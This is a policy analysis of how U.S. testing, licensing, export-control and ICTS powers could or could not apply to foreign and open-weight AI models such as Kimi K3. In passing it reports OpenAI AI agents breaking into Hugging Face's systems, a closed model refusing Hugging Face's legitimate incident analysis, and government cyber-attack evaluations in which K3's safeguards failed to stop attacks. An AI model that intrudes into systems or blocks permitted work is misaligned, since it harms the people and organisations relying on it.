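# What U.S. AI Testing Rules Can and Cannot Do About Foreign and Open-Weight Models

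## How testing could become a condition of selling AI in the United States

Governments often require proof that a product is safe before a company may sell it. A drug manufacturer cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until aviation authorities certify the design. Federal law has no such requirement for AI. The government tests some of the most advanced models before release, but only when the developer agrees.

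During 2026, a run of security incidents and the arrival of cheap, capable Chinese models brought a stricter rule into the debate. Under this market-access rule, companies could offer or use a model commercially in the United States only if it had passed safety tests. It is easy to see how this would work for an American company that sells access to a model on its own servers, but harder to see when the developer is in another country or has published the model for anyone to copy. Some of the models that U.S. companies now use are both foreign and free to copy.

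### How a model reaches a customer

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international AI rules, describes them as the parameters that scale the signals between artificial neurons and so determine how an input becomes an output. Training sets the weights and takes enormous computing power. After that, anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, even without the developer's agreement.

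The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets others use the model only through a service, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. People often call open-weight models "open source", although many developers keep their training data and code private, and some attach licences that restrict use. Neither limit matters much here, because the downloaded weights work the same way regardless.

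The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI has offered its Kimi K3 model both as a service and as downloadable weights. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. For the eleven days in between, customers could use K3 only as a service, sending questions to Moonshot, which ran the model and returned the answers. A regulator that objected during that time would have had only Moonshot to deal with.

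Publishing the weights opened other routes. A model repository can store the file, and a cloud provider can load it onto its own servers and charge for access. The American customer then deals with an intermediary, a firm that stores, serves or sells access to a model someone else made. A U.S. company can also download the weights, run them on its own or leased machines, and build K3 into a product such as a customer-service assistant. That company is a deployer, and its customers may never learn who made the model. Individuals can also download the weights and run them privately. K3 is far too large for a home computer, with 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, but smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

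A rule can place duties on any of these four actors, and one firm may fill more than one role. Hugging Face is an intermediary because it runs a large model repository. It was also a deployer of a foreign model when it analysed a July 2026 break-in to its systems by AI agents from OpenAI. It first tried a closed U.S. model, but that model's safeguards (the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests) misclassified the analysis as hacking. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up z.AI, on its own infrastructure.

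Anyone who has a model's weights can also alter them by training the model further, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or merging it with another model. The resulting derivative may have a new name and a publisher with no connection to the original developer.

### Tests, inspections and licences

"Testing" can mean two quite different activities. One is evaluation, in which testers run a model on set tasks to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. They might ask it to find exploitable flaws in software, or try to get it to give instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. They need little besides the model itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3.

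An inspection examines the organisation that made the model. Inspectors look at training records, unreleased versions and the developer's internal use of its models, and they may interview staff or visit premises. All of this requires the developer's cooperation.

Testing rules also differ in what happens if a developer declines. If testing is voluntary, the developer can refuse and still release the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing body, works on this basis. According to CSIS, it has agreements to evaluate models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a licence, releasing a model without prior approval is an offence. A middle option is to let developers release models without approval but give an official the power to order a halt.

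A market-access rule works like a licence to sell. A developer that fails the tests, or refuses to take them, cannot sell its model in the United States. The rule need not restrict what the developer trains or what it sells in other countries.

### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

For most of President Trump's second term, the administration opposed regulating AI developers. Its position shifted somewhat in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a possible order that would require models with serious security implications to be proven safe before public release, but the order it issued was milder.

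The President signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The order is mostly about defending government and private computer systems. Section 3 gives several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to set up a scheme for testing models. They are to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They are also to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government access to such a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other "trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one.

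Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models, so the section cannot be the basis for such a market-access rule. The provision does not bind Congress, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

Ten days later, on June 12, the administration used one of those powers, export-control law, to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. A commentary by the legal research group LawAI pointed out that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, and called the result a "de facto licensing regime". The ban had ended by early August, but it showed that the government can coerce a developer even while its testing scheme is voluntary, at least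 where the developer is American and holds the weights.

The agencies finished the framework on about August 1. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended briefings or heard about them, and those people's accounts differ slightly on open-weight models.

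Reports differ on which open models the framework exempts. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote that it asks for submissions only from makers of closed U.S. models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity capabilities, and that it exempts open models from U.S. companies. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also described the exemption as covering American open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three people familiar with the policy and reported that the vetting does not apply to any open-weight models. They mentioned Chinese developers among those active in the field.

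All the accounts agree that, for now, nobody is asking Moonshot to submit a model like Kimi K3. Their disagreement over the exemption matters more for what the administration might do next. If the exemption covers all open-weight models, the administration would in effect have decided that they do not need this kind of review. If it covers only American models, the government has taken no position on foreign ones and could still treat them more harshly.

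Participation is less optional than the word "voluntary" suggests. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem surfaced afterwards. That pressure falls mainly on large American companies, which are also the ones that have seen the rules. More than 25 organisations from the left and right sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework, after a preview that largely left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). The framework was still unpublished as of about September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*.

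### The bills in Congress

Section 3(c) leaves mandatory testing to Congress, where members have made several proposals. The most detailed began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk or face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and that states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. The draft would also have CAISI oversee evaluations of both American and foreign competitors' AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

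On July 23 the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte described it as part of the same broader effort in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no separate rules for foreign developers or open-weight models, but its general definitions cover both. A "frontier developer" is any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so the company's nationality is irrelevant. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to others for use, modification or copying, which fits publishing a model's weights.

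The duties grow with the size of the company:

| Developer | Threshold over the preceding 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond the computing threshold | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a risk framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, and file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department |
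| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its risk controls are adequate |

The last row involves full inspection, because the verifiers can demand unredacted records and access to personnel and systems. It is also the row that a foreign start-up giving its weights away is least likely to reach, since the thresholds depend on revenue as well as spending. The Commerce Department could raise any of the thresholds by regulation, but the bill gives it no power to lower them.

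The bill gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", provided the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If the law had been in force in July, and if K3 exceeded the computing threshold, Moonshot might have had to file one report when it launched the service and another when it published the weights eleven days later.

The other provision is an emergency order. A developer needs no approval to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict one that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The underlying definition of catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover versions that anyone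 had fine-tuned, compressed or merged, as well as later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This includes distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A company that had independently downloaded the weights before the order would be bound only if it fell into that last group.

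The bill, H.R. 9925, was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Speaker Mike Johnson did not intend to act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a bill that would go further by letting the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also owe a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks. These terms come from Senate aides and others, as relayed in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof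 that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The companies named in these accounts, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, are all American. No text had been published by mid-September, so it was unclear how the bill would treat foreign developers or published weights. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

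Other proposals differ mainly in how far they trust the industry. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a vote on S. 2938, which would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender obtained. Semafor reports that Representative Ro Khanna has called for new models to be certified, which is closer to a licence than anything in the FRONTIER Act. In a blog post that Just Security quoted, Anthropic opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but favoured policies to stop companies based in a rival authoritarian state from distilling American models.

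### MacCarthy's proposal

Mark MacCarthy, a scholar of technology policy, made the case for a full market-access rule in August 2026, in the Just Security article already cited. Kimi K3 had been released, and U.S. officials had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denied. The officials were also floating restrictions aimed at Chinese models, which MacCarthy regards as protectionism in the guise of safety. He proposes instead to test every sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, open or closed, for the same dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and escape from human control. Only models that passed would be allowed on the U.S. market, and the authorities could withdraw a model if later testing exposed a flaw that the first round had missed.

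MacCarthy leaves open who would do the testing. It could be CAISI, working through a network of vetted auditors, or an industry body under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American broker-dealers. MacCarthy accepts that passing would not guarantee safety, but he expects testing to reduce the risk to a manageable level.

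MacCarthy's proposal is attractively even-handed, and parts of it have support from companies that disagree about much else. Anthropic favours safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The 179 original signatories of an industry letter, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, asked for continued access to open models with "proportionate safeguards". But they did not endorse a market-access rule by signing, and MacCarthy himself makes the step from safeguards to compulsory testing.

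Six things need to be true for the rule to protect Americans from a dangerous foreign model with public weights and to have the wider benefits he hopes for, though he does not set out his argument as a chain of premises.

1. U.S. law reaches the right actors. MacCarthy attaches the condition to the model, whereas courts and agencies act against people and companies. On each route that K3 can take to an American customer, there has to be somebody whom the United States can hold responsible.

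2. Foreign developers would submit their models. The rule offers them access to American customers in exchange for taking the tests, so that access has to be worth more to them than the cost, delay and exposure involved.

3. Their governments would permit it. MacCarthy concedes that China might not want a U.S. agency testing its models. His reply is that China already imposes a similar condition: any developer, foreign or domestic, must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China that a model meets its content rules before offering it to the public there.

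4. Testing reveals enough. The testers have to detect dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards in the model as Americans will actually use it, which may be a modified version, and they have to do so with whatever access the developer and its government allow.

5. A refusal removes the model. When a model fails, or its developer never submits it, Americans have to stop using it, or at least enough of them do for the danger to fall appreciably.

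6. The rule encourages other countries to cooperate. MacCarthy would ultimately prefer a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept, and he suggested inviting China to help design one at the U.S.-China talks on AI planned for September 2026. An American testing requirement would have to make such an arrangement more likely, or at the very least not put it further out of reach.

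## Whom U.S. law can reach

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for three powers. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a country's power to make rules for someone's conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of its courts to hear a case against that person and issue a binding judgment. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance, for example by seizing property or making arrests. In practice, a country can use this last power only within its own borders unless another country helps.

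When a company in California breaks a federal law, the United States can apply the law, hear the case and enforce the judgment. It has less power over a developer in Beijing with no American office, staff, bank account or servers. Congress can make it unlawful for that developer to publish a new model's weights without taking a required test, if it drafts the statute carefully. A federal court might be able to hear the government's case against a developer that skipped the test, although this is less certain. But if the developer ignored the judgment, American officials would have nothing to seize and nobody to arrest. They could ask a Chinese court to collect the fine, but courts rarely enforce another country's penal or regulatory orders, even when the two countries are friendly.

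Whether U.S. law reaches the right actors therefore depends mostly on which of the actors involved in getting a model to an American user have people or property in the United States.

### What Congress would have to write

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States. Congress can override that presumption, and the Supreme Court has explained in three decisions how clearly Congress must do so.

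In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the alleged fraud took place in Florida, but the share transaction it affected took place in Australia. The Court decided that the relevant section of the Securities Exchange Act focused on transactions, so it did not cover a foreign one. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, a law review article, quotes the opinion: "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none."

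Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) describes how the Supreme Court turned the presumption that U.S. statutes apply only within the United States into a two-step test in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). A court first looks for a clear indication that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's "focus" and checks whether the conduct relevant to that focus happened in the United States.

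The U.S. Supreme Court made the test stricter in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from six foreign parties that used its trademarks without permission. They made the goods in Europe and sold most of them abroad, though some ended up with American buyers, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct*. The Court threw out the award. Five justices held that U.S. trademark law applies only where the infringing use in commerce is domestic. The other four thought it was enough that consumer confusion arose in the United States.

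On the majority's view, harm to Americans does not bring foreign conduct within a statute that does not specify whether it applies abroad. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", but the Court repeated in *Abitron* that a reference to foreign commerce does not make a statute extraterritorial. If the bill relied on that phrase alone, its duties would probably not extend to what a developer does in Beijing.

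Congress could fix this with a sentence stating that a testing statute covers any developer, wherever located, that makes a model available to people in the United States. The federal money-laundering statute at issue in *RJR Nabisco*, for example, expressly applies "outside the United States" when the defendant is a U.S. national. Transnational Litigation Blog points out that express words are not strictly necessary, because in *RJR Nabisco* the Court inferred foreign reach from the structure of a racketeering law. But the Court also asked in that case whether Congress had "affirmatively and unmistakably" instructed that the law apply to foreign conduct, and it repeated those words in *Abitron*, so a drafter would be unwise to rely on inference.

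Congress could also forbid anyone to offer, host or commercially use an untested model in the United States. The EU's AI Act similarly covers models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Because a U.S. law of this kind would regulate domestic conduct, it would hardly need to apply abroad. But a court would still have to decide whether someone who uploads a file in Beijing has "offered" it in the United States.

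The government would also need a court with power over the developer. Most federal appeals courts used to require that a foreign defendant have sufficient "minimum contacts" with the place of the lawsuit, the same standard that binds state courts, according to Jenner & Block's *US Supreme Court Opens the Door to More Flexible Personal Jurisdiction Test* (2025). The Supreme Court relaxed this requirement in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, unanimously upholding a law that treated the PLO and the Palestinian Authority as having consented to terrorism suits in American courts if they engaged in specified conduct. SCOTUSblog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* gives two grounds for the holding: the law tied jurisdiction to conduct involving the United States, and it concerned sensitive foreign policy that belongs to the political branches.

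A testing statute could include a similar consent clause for developers that make powerful models available to Americans. A company that bills American customers every month would be easy to bring into a U.S. court under either standard. A company that has only put a file on a public website would be harder to reach, and the justices declined to define the outer limits of the new approach, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules On Fifth Amendment Due Process Analysis* (2025).

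### Five routes to an American user

If Congress passed a well-drafted market-access statute, with fines, court orders and criminal penalties for willful violations, the government's options would depend on how a model reached the United States.

| Route | Whom the government could order, and to do what | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer with a U.S. subsidiary | The subsidiary: stop selling, submit the model, produce the records it controls | Fines paid from U.S. assets; contempt of court; prosecution of local managers |
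| Foreign developer selling only online access | The developer, on paper; U.S. resellers, payment firms and business customers: stop dealing with it | Loss of American revenue; fines on the U.S. firms |
| Foreign developer that only posts weights | The developer, on paper; a U.S. repository: take down the file | Almost none against the developer; fines on the repository |
| U.S. cloud firm serving those weights | The cloud firm: stop serving the model, or hand over the weights for evaluation | Fines, contempt, prosecution |
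| U.S. company running them privately | The company: stop using the model and delete its copies | The same, if the government finds out |

A foreign developer's U.S. subsidiary gives the government the most leverage, because it has a bank account and employees, and because the developer presumably set it up to make money. But a developer that finds the tests too intrusive can end that leverage by closing its American office and continuing from abroad.

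A foreign developer that sells only online access to its model answers every query itself, so it could cut off American users if it wanted to. If it refused, the government could still act against the American firms that process its payments or resell its service, and against companies that build products on it. A determined individual could probably keep an account through a foreign intermediary, but a bank or a hospital is unlikely to try, and most commercial use would end.

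Posting weights removes nearly all of this leverage, since the developer has no customers to lose and nothing to switch off. The government could still freeze assets that pass through American banks, charge executives who might travel to a country that extradites to the United States, and order an American repository to remove the file. But the developer could post the same file to a Chinese repository the same day, and the order would not bind its operator.

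American cloud firms are much easier to regulate. They are large and keep records, and the government can fine them without Beijing's help. They also hold the weights, so a statute could require them to submit a model for evaluation without its developer's consent, though they could not give inspectors access to the developer's training records or premises. They currently do little testing of their own. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official who worked on AI diplomacy, the only time a major provider has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model was when Microsoft announced it would host DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the assessment to the customer.

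The licence for Kimi K3 gives regulators another way to intervene. Any company that runs a model-as-a-service business and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. A large American provider would therefore need a contract with Moonshot, which the U.S. government could forbid it to sign.

The law is simple for a private deployer, a company that runs K3 on its own servers, but the use is hard to detect because the company sends no traffic to China and buys nothing from a cloud provider's catalogue. Regulators would have to rely on audits, whistleblowers or declarations in government contracts. The statute would also have to forbid use, because a law that regulated only sales would not cover a company that downloads the model for free for its own purposes.

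### The Kaspersky precedent

No such statute exists, so the executive branch would have to use the powers it already has. The nearest fit is the Commerce Department's information and communications technology and services (ICTS) programme. Under Executive Order 13873, the department can prohibit transactions in technology from companies under the jurisdiction or control of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia.

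Its best-known use was against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The *Final Determination* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the Commerce Department that runs the programme, shows how much the case depended on the company's American presence. Kaspersky sold its products through a Massachusetts corporation. After the department sent it a subpoena in May 2022, the company supplied documents, met officials and proposed ways to reduce the risk. The process took almost three years from the Justice Department's referral in August 2021.

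The ban took effect in two stages. From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for the products concerned. From September 29, it could not send updates to existing customers, and nobody could resell the software in the United States or build it into another product. The ban covered sales to any U.S. citizen, permanent resident or company, wherever located, according to Campus Technology's *Federal Ban of Kaspersky Sales Cites 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024). Violations carried civil penalties, and wilful violations carried criminal penalties.

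Copies already on American computers stayed legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security urged people to switch to another vendor but said they would face no legal penalties for using existing products. IT Brew (2024) reported that users could also download and install updates themselves. The Bureau chose not to ban continued use, although the executive order covers the "use" of foreign technology as well as its sale.

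The choice made little difference for antivirus software. A program that no longer receives automatic descriptions of new malware gets steadily less useful, so most customers had reason to stop using it anyway. But Kimi K3 needs nothing from Moonshot after the download. If Commerce copied the Kaspersky order exactly, an American company that already had the weights could keep running them indefinitely with no loss of performance.

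Commerce still has considerable power to restrict new commercial offerings. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the ICTS programme could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or routing traffic to Chinese services, and describes two ways to do so. The department could designate a single developer, as it did with Kaspersky, or prohibit a category of technology from any Chinese or Russian supplier, as it did for connected vehicles in January 2025.

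Moonshot's lack of an American subsidiary would probably not prevent this. In the Kaspersky case, the department had to find a person under U.S. jurisdiction and a foreign interest in the property. It cited the Massachusetts company to meet the first requirement and a Russian company's rights in the software to meet the second. With K3, an American cloud provider could meet the first and Moonshot's licence the second. The foreign interest would be harder to show for a model published with almost no conditions.

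The programme suits a ban better than the neutral testing that MacCarthy wants. Commerce acted against Kaspersky because Russian law obliged the company to help Russia's security services, and said the quality of the software did not matter. The programme would not cover a dangerous model from France or California, but Commerce could still prohibit a Chinese model because of who made it, even if the model passed every safety test. Commerce could use test results to choose among Chinese models, as *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes, but that would implement at most half of MacCarthy's rule.

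In summer 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models, and the White House considered an order that would have let U.S. companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials worried about stifling innovation stopped both, and that interest in restrictions revived after K3 appeared.

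### Exempt information and intangible imports

The ICTS programme's legal basis has a weakness. The programme relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. But an exemption that Congress added to IEEPA, often called the Berman Amendment, denies the President authority to regulate the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. The exemption lists publications, films and artworks among its examples.

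Whether a file of model weights belongs on that list is unsettled. The weights are a published document in that anyone can obtain and study them, and a person who downloads them is importing data. But people mostly want them for running the model, which makes them look more like software than a book. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls an AI model and its outputs "arguably informational materials" and notes that one litigant has already made the argument in court.

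Past cases give the government reason for caution. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok, largely because the restrictions would have interfered with users' exchange of videos. Congress later passed a separate statute against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it against a free-speech challenge in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Kaspersky order avoided the problem with the 2020 restrictions by exempting the company's threat-intelligence, training and consulting services that were "purely informational or educational in nature".

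IEEPA also authorizes financial sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that the government could sanction Chinese companies that distil American models. Sanctions that blocked all dealings with Moonshot would make it unlawful for a large U.S. cloud firm to sign the agreement that K3's licence requires. For a company too small to need that agreement, the effect would again depend on how a court classified the weights.

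In his Just Security article, MacCarthy makes another suggestion for the distillation complaints: a company whose intellectual property a rival has stolen should go to the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency that investigates unfair imports. The ITC can order customs officers to keep infringing goods out of the country, or order a company to stop selling those already inside.

A 2015 ruling prevents the International Trade Commission (ITC) from blocking imports of data sent electronically. ClearCorrect, which made transparent dental braces, sent scans of patients' teeth to an affiliate in Pakistan. The affiliate worked out the successive positions of the teeth and sent digital models back to Texas, where ClearCorrect printed the braces. A competitor, Align Technology, complained that this infringed its patents, and the ITC ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files.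 In *ClearCorrect Operating v. International Trade Commission*, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit overturned the order by two votes to one. The trade statute covers the importation of "articles", and the majority held that this means material things, not electronic data.

Model weights arrive over the internet, as ClearCorrect's tooth files did. The ITC could presumably stop a shipment of hard drives containing K3, but the weights can be downloaded instead. A wronged company could still sue an American distributor in an ordinary court. The ITC route deals with theft, so it would not cover an original model that could help someone build a weapon.

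### Export controls and the Entity List

U.S. officials have also discussed using export controls against Chinese models. MacCarthy called it puzzling to impose export controls on imports, and the law supports his point. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to license exports, including technology that someone in the United States reveals to a foreign national. Cremean (2025) found in *AI Export Controls* that existing controls on AI software are narrow and apply only to niche closed-weight systems.

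The export rules largely exempt published software and technology that people can freely obtain, so an American developer that publishes a model's weights takes them outside most of those rules. The Biden administration planned a control category that would have covered model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence. It does not forbid anyone to download a listed company's models, though a listing may make corporate lawyers wary of them. A source told Axios that adding Chinese AI labs to the list would effectively cut off American access to their models, but the case of Zhipu, a developer that now calls itself z.AI, suggests otherwise. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face ran its GLM 5.2 model in July 2026, and the American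 coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built Zhipu models into their products.

Export controls can hurt a developer by restricting its supply of chips. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for several countries through which chips might be diverted, including Thailand, where a White House official has alleged that Moonshot used a cluster of advanced chips. The rule could make the next Chinese model slower and more expensive to train. In principle, Washington could offer easier access to chips in exchange for safety testing, but this would need the developer's agreement and would not affect weights already in circulation.

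### How the government stopped Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department can move much faster against an American company, as the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 shows. In a June 12 letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls for every destination outside the United States and for foreign persons inside it, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The controls covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off both models late the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

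A senior official later blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable's vulnerabilities, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The episode took eighteen days, compared with almost three years for Kaspersky.

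Bloomberg made the letter's legal basis public on June 16. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, Commerce used an "is informed" notice, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a small group of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

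The directive is weakest on whether using Fable counts as an "export", since a user types a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to its release. The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory that can ask enough questions may be able to reproduce much of the model, a process called distillation. The essay describes this as a considerable stretch and calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23.

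Still, a legally doubtful order can be effective while it is in force. Cremean argues that courts tend to uphold agencies' decisions on exports, and a company that defied such an order would risk criminal penalties. The government may not even need to send a letter. On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted, according to RANE, a risk-analysis firm.

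Commerce could not have done the same to Moonshot. A licence requirement affects companies that need the department's permission to export, and Moonshot was bringing a Chinese model into the United States. Anthropic's nationality explains only part of the difference, because the company also held the only authorised copies of the weights, so turning off its service made the models unavailable. If it had published Fable's weights before June 12, the export rules would probably no longer have covered them, and people could have kept running downloaded copies after the service was switched off.

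## Whether a foreign developer would submit its model

A developer in Beijing that U.S. courts cannot easily punish could still have a commercial reason to take American safety tests, because passing would let it sell to American customers. The strength of that reason depends on how much the company earns in the United States, how much of that it would lose without approval, and what the tests would cost. The Chinese government might also refuse to let the company submit its model, but that matters only if the company wants approval.

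### When submitting pays

Let R be the yearly profit a developer could make in the United States with approval, and s the share of that profit it would keep without approval. Let q be the chance that its model passes, and c the cost of applying, including testing fees, sales lost during the wait, and any harm from disclosing information.

A developer that never applies keeps sR. One that applies makes R if it passes and sR if it fails, and pays c either way, so on average it ends up with qR + (1 − q)sR − c. Applying is therefore the better choice when:

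q(1 − s)R > c

The left side is the profit that depends on approval, multiplied by the chance of getting it. The table gives two examples with invented numbers.

| | Developer that sells access | Developer that gives weights away |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly U.S. profit with approval (R) | $100 million | $5 million |
| Share kept without approval (s) | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of passing (q) | 70% | 70% |
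| Expected gain from applying, q(1 − s)R | $63 million | $0.7 million |
| Cost of applying (c) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Decision | Submit | Do not submit |

For the developer that sells access, $90 million depends on approval, so it would apply even with a 12% chance of passing. The other developer would not apply even if it were certain to pass, because only $1 million depends on the result. American companies can run its model without paying it, and it would keep most of its small revenue even without approval.

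The formula assumes that failing is no worse than never applying. But a published failure could put off customers in Europe or Asia, and a developer facing that risk would want better odds of passing before it applied.

Delay is also a bigger burden for a developer that publishes weights. A company that sells access can open its service in other countries while Americans wait. Weights are available everywhere once they are online, so the developer would have to hold them back from everyone. Zhipu released six versions of its main model in about eleven months, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). A 30-day wait, the maximum under the June order's voluntary framework, would be nearly half the average time between versions.

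The chance of passing depends on what the tests measure. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, TechInformed reported. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 with their safeguards switched off. But K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 ought to pass a rule that capped hacking ability wherever those American models did, but it would probably fail one that required working safeguards.

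Disclosure could be the biggest drawback of submitting for Moonshot in particular, because of the U.S. accusations over distillation and Nvidia chips. Evaluating the finished model would reveal little about either accusation, but inspecting training records could give the U.S. government evidence for a case against the company. Moonshot might refuse such an inspection even if it had a good chance of passing the safety tests.

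### What American customers are worth

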